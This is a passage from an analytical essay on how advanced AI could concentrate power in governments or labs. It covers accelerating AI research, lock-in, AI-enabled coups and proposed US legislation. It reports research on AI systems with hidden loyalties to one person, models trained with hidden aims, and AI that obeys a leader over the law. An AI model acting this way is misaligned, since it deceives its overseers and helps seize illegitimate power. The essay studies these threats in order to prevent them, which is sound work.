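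A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers can do. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates the size of that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Better models come from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

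speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in work × speed-up in experiment compute).

Without a speed-up in experiment compute, researchers must do four to nine times as much work for methods to improve two to three times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that work and compute matter equally. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, so Anthropic still needs its researchers.

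The public can't check METR's main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing its methods could intensify the race that worries METR. But Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR admitted that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

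In a public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a doubling. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling due to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an unpublished version of the report that was less confident, calling it plausible that the company had already passed that mark, and says that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

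At twice the old pace, AI advances as much during an eleven-week assessment as it used to in 22 weeks. The testing that Anthropic promised the government in June happens before a release, but this acceleration happens inside the lab, on models it may not release for months. Officials still have more power than outside evaluators. METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish, whereas Congress could subpoena the full evidence, as Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The government would still need experts to understand that evidence, and it has few.

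### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The paper uses a demanding benchmark for restraint, an international ban on training models above a certain amount of compute, enforced by inspections.

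| Group | Examples | How reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Untracked chips, new chip factories, defeated monitoring | Two difficult to reverse, one reversible |
| Compute limits | Training spread over many small sites, more efficient methods | Two difficult, two almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A lab trains one, its weights get out, it runs by itself | All three almost impossible |
| Politics | Dependence on AI, company influence, refusal of inspections | Two difficult, three reversible |

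More efficient methods may matter most, because automated research would speed up their development. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a number that inspectors can find in one place. If training time stays the same, the model would take about 400 chips after five years at the slow rate. At the fast rate, it would take about 28 after two years, which inspectors could easily miss.

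A dangerous model is also much easier to run than to train. A model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a few, and its weights can take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore thinks governments need to act before anyone trains such a model, although nobody knows exactly when it would be too late.

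Barnett classifies companies' influence as reversible. The US election results in November 2026 fit this view, since the AI industry spent heavily and gained little. Dependence is harder to reverse, because if hospitals, banks and the army all rely on a lab's models, a government that restricts the lab also harms those institutions.

How far governments seem to have lost control already depends on the benchmark. The paper uses a worldwide halt, which requires rivals to cooperate and inspectors to find nearly every large group of chips. A government that only wants authority over the labs in its own territory needs much less. In June, for example, the United States got Anthropic to withdraw two models in an evening.

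### What firms will still need

A lab that automates its work still needs land, electricity and chips. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Anthropic's spending commitments for computing power and infrastructure already come to roughly $170 million per employee. As models do more of the research, more of a lab's value will depend on equipment and less on researchers, who can resign or emigrate.

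Automating AI research would make labs easier to seize. If models running in a lab's data centres did most of the research, a government could take control of the models by seizing the data centres. It would still have to pay for electricity and new chips, but it would have much less to fear from staff resignations.

AI would also give the state better tools for using its authority. It can monitor camera feeds continuously, search company accounts and check whether a firm is following an order. Bullock and colleagues warn that perfect enforcement could be oppressive, because many laws are tolerable only when officials use discretion. The same tools could help a small regulator supervise a large lab, though the regulator would probably rent them from that lab or one of its rivals. A government could therefore gain much more power over its citizens while depending more on the firms that supply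 its AI.

### Handing decisions to AI

Governments and firms could lose authority if they let AI make decisions. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever do this. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

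Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

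There is a case for letting AI make some decisions, since if an AI makes fewer fatal mistakes than a doctor or a driver, more people will die if a human has to decide. But Amodei's distinction is clearer for a car than for a government department, where thousands of small tasks add up to a policy. An official who must approve 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. The official can still legally refuse any of them, but will rarely have time to find a reason. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push institutions in this direction, since a firm or an army that waits for human approval will be slower than one that doesn't.

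## How the contest could do lasting damage to civilisation

Some researchers fear that the contest over AI could cause permanent harm, because the people who caused it would also have the power to stop others from undoing it. Societies recover from most other political mistakes. A new government can cancel a contract, a court can strike down an order, and a country can rebuild an industry that a bad policy ruined.

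### What counts as lasting damage

*Lock-in* means that a state of affairs becomes very hard to reverse, possibly for a very long time. Some lock-ins would be welcome, such as a permanent end to slavery. A harmful one could lead to a *derailed civilisation*, in which humanity survives but follows a much worse path than it might have, for example under a worldwide dictatorship lasting centuries.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as threats to humanity's long-term potential. A stable worldwide tyranny might fall outside this definition because it could leave a successful revolt possible, though very unlikely. Humanity would then keep its potential but lose most of what it could have expected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) therefore uses a wider test, based on how likely good outcomes remain rather than whether they are possible.

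If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2% chance of falling each year, it has a 13% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, it has a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. AI could therefore do enormous damage by making a ruler's fall much less likely each year, even if it made no ruler invincible.

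### Why AI might make bad rule harder to reverse

Rulers usually lose power because their soldiers and officials desert them, because they die and their heirs quarrel, or because a foreign enemy defeats them. Automating armies and government offices would make desertion less of a threat. A ruler's death might also matter less. *AGI and Lock-In* argues that AGI could preserve a detailed record of someone's goals and run institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years. And if one country gained a very large lead in AI, foreign enemies might be unable to defeat it.

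A short period of secure rule could also lead to a much longer one. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in a short post (MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*). As an invented example, a regime with a constant 2% yearly risk of falling will almost certainly be gone within three centuries. But if it uses its time in power to become more secure, so that the yearly risk is 2% for 25 years, 1% for the next 25, and keeps halving every 25 years, it has about a 37% chance of never falling.

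MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the developments that could set the course of the far future, in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He thinks such developments are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, but writes in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* that he is not very confident they will happen. Both pieces were published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

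### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

An *AI-enabled coup* is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI instead of broad human support. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons research, which was well beyond the models of the time. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson explains that the danger rises sharply once AI can replace people entirely, because a leader still needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials as long as AI only assists them.

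Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce that openly obeys a single leader. They do not expect this by default, since the public and other officials would press for systems that obey the law. But a president or chief executive could use their authority to demand obedient systems, especially in a crisis. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do when a court and a president disagree about what the law requires.

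Another risk factor is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while secretly working for one person. Researchers have already trained models with simple hidden aims, though the report judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. It could become harder to find as models improve. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation to the next without any employee noticing.

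The remaining factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use far stronger AI than everyone else. They might be executives whose lab has pulled ahead, or officials who have classified the best models. Exclusive access makes the other two factors worse, because a leader with the best AI adviser would find it easier to win political arguments for obedient systems, and auditors with weaker tools would be less likely to detect a hidden loyalty.

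Someone plotting a coup might not need to control most of the armed forces. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson explains why, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In Singh's account, soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they tend to side with whoever they expect to win. A minority can therefore succeed if everyone else stands aside. This matters for the design of military AI, because systems that did nothing in a constitutional crisis could help a coup succeed.

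### A head of government who escapes legal limits

An elected leader trying to seize power would probably start by weakening the courts, the legislature and the press while keeping the appearance of legality. AI could then make surveillance and selective prosecution easier, and replace officials who might refuse orders or leak information. If the security forces were automated too, the leader could ignore the remaining limits.

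For this to happen, the state would have to automate jobs in which people can now refuse orders, the AI systems doing those jobs would have to obey the leader over the law, and opponents would have to fail to stop either change in time. Davidson thinks the danger could arise and be settled within one four-year term, before voters can vote again.

The early stages have many precedents. The Forethought report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but few of the attempts were in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect others to do the same. Elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on their power are a greater danger to these countries. Davidson's examples are Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the 1970s, and Hungary, where the government pressured media that criticised it.

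AI can already help with this kind of erosion. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance and can automate censorship. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that emergency powers can become permanent if the law doesn't force the state to give them up afterwards. An AI surveillance system makes this more likely, because the state has already paid for it and it costs little to keep running.

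The best objection is that a leader would have to take many visible steps, and opponents could react to each one. In Anthropic's case, a judge suspended most of the government's measures within three weeks of the company's lawsuit. American soldiers also swear loyalty to the Constitution, not to the president. Davidson agrees that the Constitution is clearly designed to limit a president's control of the military, but he is not confident that its text would forbid an automated force that obeyed only the president, since the framers never considered one.

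### A firm's leaders who gain power over the state

A lab could gain power over its government by automating its own research and pulling far ahead of its rivals. Its leaders might restrict the best models to themselves for security or secrecy. If the state then came to rely on the lab for military and administrative systems that nobody else could properly inspect, the leaders could exploit a hidden loyalty to them built into the systems, or threaten to withdraw the systems.

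A coup by an AI lab would require a long lead, a state that depends on one supplier, and auditors who cannot find what the lab has hidden. Nobody inside the lab could expose the plan, which becomes easier to ensure as AI replaces the staff. The host of the podcast on which Davidson appeared stresses Davidson's view that nobody at a leading lab is planning a coup today. The worry is that an opportunity could arise later.

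There is some evidence for the early steps. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) observes that labs use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and that outsiders know very little about this use. It warns that a lab could accumulate power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions. Anthropic's redactions to METR's 2026 assessment show that even an invited outsider is limited in what it can publish.

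The market is also concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through developer interfaces, according to a 2025 figure in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). But three firms can still check one another. Davidson argues that a coup becomes much harder if it requires the leaders of several labs to conspire, because each might refuse or reveal the plan.

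Few companies have overthrown governments. Davidson mentions an American fruit company that helped arrange a coup in a much poorer country, but he knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried to seize power. Arms makers need soldiers to use their weapons, and governments buy from several of them. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a dominant AI lab would leave governments without comparable alternative suppliers.

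In the United States, the second obstacle grew in 2026 as the Pentagon added AI suppliers. An American lab would also have to overcome a government that can cut off its exports, its permits and perhaps its chips. The East India Company ruled Bengal without ever ruling Britain, and a small country that runs its public services on a foreign lab's models similarly has far less protection than the lab's home country.

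### What the 10% estimate rests on

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Davidson guesses that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years. He puts the risk at about 2% if political trends continue without AI, so he thinks AI makes a coup roughly five times as likely. Spread evenly over the 30 years, that is about 0.35% a year with AI and 0.07% without it, but he expects the risk to be concentrated in the period when AI becomes very powerful. He gives no number for the next five years but says he cannot rule out a coup in that time.

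Davidson estimated the figure by judgement rather than calculating it from data. He based it on his expectation that AI will keep improving rapidly, on the American government's lack of interest in regulating AI companies, and on its difficulty in restraining the president. Changing one such judgement can change the figure a lot. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI becomes capable enough, a 50% chance that safeguards are then weak, a 40% chance that somebody then tries to seize power and a 50% chance that the attempt works. Multiplying these invented numbers gives 8%, the amount Davidson attributes to AI. If the chance of weak safeguards is 25% instead, the result is 4%.

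Events since the interview have changed some of his premises. METR's findings at Anthropic support his expectation of rapid progress, but the government has taken a much stronger interest in AI companies, with testing agreements, export orders and subpoenas. This should lower the risk from a lab's leaders. It does not clearly lower the total risk, because a head of government has more AI to misuse when the government can direct the labs.

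### A government and a firm that nobody else can check

Power could become dangerously concentrated without either side defeating the other. A government might protect its favourite lab from competitors and regulators, while the lab gives the government its best models first. Officials would classify the work, so legislators, judges and rival firms could no longer see enough to object. This arrangement would last only if the partners had a large lead over everyone else and kept agreeing on how to share the gains.

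Some economists and other researchers expect a merger of this kind. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which security worries turn the largest AI companies into public-private partnerships inside the security state. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that corporate and military power are already becoming more intertwined because states depend on privately controlled infrastructure. The National Security Agency's use of Anthropic's Mythos is a modest example of closeness, and the White House's unpublished framework for testing models is a modest example of secrecy.

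Yet the Pentagon was trying to expel Anthropic at the same time. The best objection is that a merger would have to end most rivalries of this kind. American agencies compete with each other, labs compete for contracts, and Congress can change hands. The most direct way to end these rivalries would be to put all frontier development into one national project.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a US project to build superintelligence before China could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. Supporters want such a project because they think superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage over every other. If it could overpower a foreign army, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over everyone else in their own country. A race would also require secrecy and speed, which would leave little room for public oversight.

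Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones.

| | One national project | Several competing labs |
|---|---|---|
| Race between Western labs | Mostly ends | Continues, but regulation can slow it and labs may also compete on safety |
| Race with China | Pooled compute could speed up American work, but bureaucracy could slow it and China might respond in kind | Depends on the lead of the best labs |
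| Theft of models | Fewer targets and more money for defence, but more determined attackers | More targets, though the government could impose high standards |
| Exposure of abuse | No domestic rival with the skill and motive to expose it | Rivals can scrutinise each other |
| Access to advanced AI | Depends on what the government allows | Labs compete to sell to more people |

A larger American lead could make a race safer, because the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing its lead. But a project meant to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. It is also unclear whether a single project would protect its models better, since it would be harder to break into but a much more valuable target.

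The Forethought note concludes that centralising AI development is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power, but that nobody should be confident either way. A single project could have internal checks and let many companies sell its models, but a government can withdraw such policies more easily than a lab can ignore its competitors. If only one lab were going to remain anyway, a public project that answered to Congress might be safer than a private monopoly.

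*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* favours spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. If only one government had the best models, its citizens and everyone else would depend on its good behaviour. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first AGI project might grow into a world government without anyone planning it, or whether competitors might soon catch up and existing governments cope.

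### Conflict that leads to haste or secrecy

A government that fears losing control of a lab may take it over in a hurry, and a lab that fears a takeover may hide its work. A rushed takeover would waste much of the lab's value. The long-term damage would be more serious if the people who know how to keep its models under control left while the models kept running.

A lab that expects officials to block its next release can keep the model for its own research. Stix and colleagues think labs may increasingly do this for commercial reasons too, since a model that speeds up research is most valuable when competitors don't have it. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice a dangerous model or a concentration of power. However, when Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and proposals, they found that most could be read to cover models that a company uses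 only internally.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rival countries have a reason to steal it or attack before it is finished. A country could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what it was building, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals still expected to win. But rivals who did not understand the project would not be racing, a project this large would be hard to hide, and a race close enough for rivals to expect to win would leave no time for caution. Such an advantage would also require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to learn how to control it.

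A government may still race even if it sees these dangers. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would change their decision.

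Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. They score the outcome as 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose one side thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*. Its expected score is 10*q* if it holds back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, if it races. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11%.

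This encouraging result depends on the low prize of 2 for a country that races alone. If its leaders expect 9, they will hold back only if they are more than 50% sure the other side will too. If they expect more than 10, they will race whatever the other side does. Cooperation therefore depends on persuading leaders that winning could lead to war, loss of control or tyranny at home. A leader who would personally control the winning system might not count tyranny as a loss.

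The evidence from 2026 is mixed. A source at Anthropic said the June export order was rushed, but the settlement gave government testers more access, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic hid a model in response. The company's lawsuit also put officials' private emails on the public record. The main objection to treating conflict as a route to disaster is that governments and firms that openly oppose each other reveal things that friendly ones would keep quiet.

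### Power that drains away without a seizure

Hadshar argued in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that the public could lose power without a coup, and that gradual changes deserve attention alongside deliberate seizures of power. Automation could reduce the public's bargaining power, and that loss would last if those who gained from it could also block any attempt to reverse it.

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an Oxford economist, describes an extreme version that he calls a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely. In his account, governments worried about growth and foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries, including energy and logistics. They can then punish a firm or a whole country by cutting off its access to AI, the equivalent of a national strike.

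In the same scenario, as in the intelligence curse, the rich and powerful lose their reason to invest in everyone else, so they have no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho notes that advanced economies built welfare states partly to prevent revolutions after industrialisation. People who were not needed as workers or soldiers would be much less able to threaten a revolution.

Carvalho also thinks people might become less capable. If AI does most skilled work, fewer people will spend years learning skills, and young people will have fewer successful adults to imitate. AI would then overtake human workers sooner, because their skills would be declining as it improved. The result could be a shrinking economy instead of the boom that many economists expect.

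He concedes that how concentrated the economy becomes depends on how easily other companies can catch up with the leaders. If strong models become cheap, no company can absorb whole industries. But he thinks institutions and human skills could collapse anyway, because cheap AI would replace workers just as effectively.

Carvalho suggests that the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. The comparison is strongest on culture, because many of these societies lost the skills, roles and beliefs that had given people status, and the effects lasted for generations. The comparison also shows that a new technology can help some people while ruining others.

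But colonised peoples also suffered invasion, epidemics and the theft of their land, so we can't tell from their losses what technology alone would do. They rarely had a vote in the country that ruled them, while citizens of rich democracies can still vote and often own property. Many colonisers also needed the people they ruled. The East India Company depended on taxes from Bengal's farmers, whereas Carvalho fears that nobody will need the public at all. The comparison fits a poor country that depends on foreign AI much better than it fits the United States.

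Carvalho offers a milder example in the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, who lost their place in society after 1868, when conscripts with rifles could beat them. No foreign army conquered Japan, so this case isolates the effect of technology and reform more cleanly. Yet many former samurai found work as officials and teachers, and the country as a whole grew richer. Carvalho's pessimism depends on the assumption that people displaced by AI would have no other jobs to go to.

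Voters still have considerable power over the industry, as their rejection of data centres in November 2026 showed. That is good evidence that the public has not already lost, but it is little help in predicting what would happen once most people's work had lost its value.

### How far to believe the forecasts

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not prove a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why courts, elections, rivals and protests all fail to correct it. Most of the scenarios above describe how someone would gain power in much more detail than how everyone else would fail to take it back.

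Capabilities also spread quickly. Chinese labs trail the best American ones by only months, and anyone can download their open models, so a plotter's opponents would have tools nearly as good. This protection weakens if progress accelerates, because a lead of a few months then means a wider gap in ability. Wider access also gives more people dangerous capabilities, so spreading AI as widely as possible is not a complete solution.

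Armies, officials and the public have often stopped would-be rulers. Davidson notes that Ghana's military handed power back after a coup because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed. He thinks advanced AI could remove this limit by replacing the people who refuse to cooperate. But that would take vast numbers of working robots and automated offices, and a country would have to build most of them before the coup, while people could still object.

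Although no tyranny has lasted forever, past failures are weaker evidence about automated rule, because every earlier ruler was mortal and depended on other people. The Soviet Union lasted about seventy years with human officials and soldiers. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a fair reply to claims that such a regime could last forever, but it does little to reassure the people who would live under it in the meantime.

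These forecasts rest mainly on argument, which is their most serious weakness. Nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup, a lab that secretly controlled an army, or a country whose rulers no longer needed its people. The data on past coups come mostly from countries without strong democratic institutions. Davidson's 10% is best understood as one informed person's judgement, and someone who accepted all his arguments could reasonably say 2% or 25%.

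Current evidence is most relevant to the risk that a head of government escapes legal limits. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies before, and AI already makes surveillance cheaper. One federal court found that the US government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic, though another upheld a related measure. None of this shows that anyone is planning a coup, and the evidence covers only the early stages of a move towards dictatorship. A permanent dictatorship would require AI that could replace soldiers and officials, and courts, soldiers and voters still have the power to prevent one.

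## Proposals for keeping both governments and firms in check

A law that helps officials stop a reckless AI lab can also help a president punish a lab that criticises him. Proposals to prevent a lasting concentration of power therefore have to restrain both governments and firms that overstep their authority. Many proposals restrain one in ways that make the other harder to restrain.

### Legal power to block a model

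When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, no law set how dangerous a model had to be before officials could act. Anthropic argued that no lab can yet build safeguards that nobody can bypass, so applying the same standard to every lab would halt nearly all new models. A statute could specify in advance which dangers justify action, who has to prove them and how a lab can appeal.

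Anthropic had proposed such a statute two days before the order. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would limit the blocking power to four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that makes any of these worse. Labs would have to hire an outside evaluator and publish the results. Under one option, an agency could act only if a lab had skipped these steps, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased, or short of time or access, or if the lab or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under another, the agency would have to ask a court for every remedy.

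These limits would make it hard for officials to favour one lab over another. But if the lab and its evaluator both missed a danger, the agency could not block the model over it, even if the agency's own experts had found it.

OpenAI's June blueprint protects labs even more. It would require the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a model, and that a lab could release it if the testers missed a deadline. CAISI is small, so it might often miss deadlines.

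| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | Main limits on that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | CAISI cannot | A deadline for the tests |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Outside evaluators, perhaps government ones later | An agency, possibly only through a court | A fixed list of violations |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private evaluators with a government licence | The commerce secretary | Written findings, time limits, a hearing and court review |
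| Senate draft, September | Still in dispute | The government | Challenge in federal court |

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act gives the government the most clearly defined power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The lab could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

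The June controls on Anthropic lasted eighteen days, so a provisional order could have covered them, but Commerce would have had to explain its decision. The Act would still let a government do a lot of damage before it lost a case. A provisional order followed by a final one could stop a lab's work on a model for 135 days, well over half of the seven-month lead that American labs had over Chinese ones in early 2026.

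The Act would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Commerce's June letter cited a different danger, that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. A future secretary could try to avoid the Act's hearing by citing export law again. The Act also would not have prevented the Pentagon's blacklist.

The bill's definition of catastrophe also leaves out most abuses of power. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so a bloodless coup would not count. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so it does not settle whether a lawful use can still be too dangerous, which Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about. The Act would therefore restrain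 labs much more than the government.

A separate bill would give the government another way to stop a model. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), labs would have to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so. That would help in an emergency, but if Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, an administration could use whichever power came with fewer conditions.

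### Who judges the evidence

Senate negotiators disagree about who should run the safety tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, who wants government experts to verify and test models.

Private evaluators can hire specialists quickly, but they have a reason to please the labs that choose them. Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases and paying them from a common fund. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the lab had failed to fix it. Evaluators would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, but they would get their licences from an official appointed by the commerce secretary,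 so an administration hostile to one lab might pressure that lab's evaluator.

Khan suggests that the government could do the testing itself, since there are only about five frontier labs, and that this might be faster and more independent. The government would then both run the tests and have the power to act on them. Khan also notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, whoever does the testing. A statute could therefore require tests that nobody yet knows how to perform.

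Appeals may not help labs much, because cases under the FRONTIER Act would go to the federal courts in Washington, including the appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in September. The requirement that the secretary justify an order could matter more than the right to appeal, although the executive branch would hold the first hearing.

Employees and state governments can expose problems that official testers miss. The bill lets state attorneys general receive reports and seek penalties, but it overrides state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before the federal tests are ready. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill drops the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, so an employee could lose their job for reporting a danger to the government.

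### Several suppliers and equal access

A government that buys critical systems from several labs is harder for any one lab to blackmail, but it can also more easily find a lab that will help with an illegal order. Suppose each lab has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that the government gets no help is 80% with one supplier, 51% with three and 17% with eight.

A system that acted only when models from two different labs agreed would restrain the government better. On the same assumptions, the chance that both models would obey an illegal order is 4%. But either lab could then disable the system by withdrawing its model. If each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of losing the system rises from 5% to almost 10%. Two-lab approval therefore makes most sense where delay is tolerable, such as in choosing surveillance targets, and least sense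 in missile defence.

Equal access to AI could help people and institutions challenge an executive branch that uses it. In an essay for Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that action. He compares this to the right to a lawyer. Legislators, judges and auditors also need strong models, since they can't check an agency's work if only the agency can analyse the records.

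A right to use the same models as the government would also need funding, because a tax office might run 10,000 copies of a model against a small business that can afford only one. Secret models are a harder problem, because a court cannot demand equal access to a system it doesn't know about. And if courts and legislatures rent their models from the labs, they become more independent of the executive but depend on firms they may have to judge.

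### Rules for how models behave

Labs can train their models to refuse to help with an illegal seizure of power. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids it to help any person or group take illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. It says Claude should refuse even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly.

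The Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's constitution, was less direct about coups in its September 2025 version, but it ruled out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding people's participation in civic life. Both companies wrote their own rules and can change them, as OpenAI has done several times. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but does not fully apply to some specialised ones. A military model without the rule on coups would be much more useful to someone planning a coup than a public chatbot.

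In principle, these rules restrain both governments and firms, because a model that refused to help with a coup would refuse a president and a chief executive alike. But they restrain a firm only if outsiders can check that its models follow them, since publishing a rule doesn't show whether a model has a hidden loyalty. For the rules to restrain a government, it has to accept models that sometimes refuse its requests, which the Pentagon did not.

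Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation. Judges or a legal panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the systems to recognise lawful oversight. Amodei would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. If these limits were written into law, the legislature would set them in public, which would address the Pentagon's complaint about unelected companies, but disputes between courts and presidents would remain.

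### Three designs for ownership

Some researchers would change who owns the most advanced AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that private companies with shareholders all over the world build AGI. He argues that investors everywhere would then have a reason to defend the companies' property rights, and rival governments would have less reason to race against them. Foreign states could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government could still block dangerous products but would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

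Bostrom also argues that his plan would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. If they owned the project in equal shares and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares today is 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, however. American citizens would also have one vote each in a public project, while shareholders' influence depends on their money.

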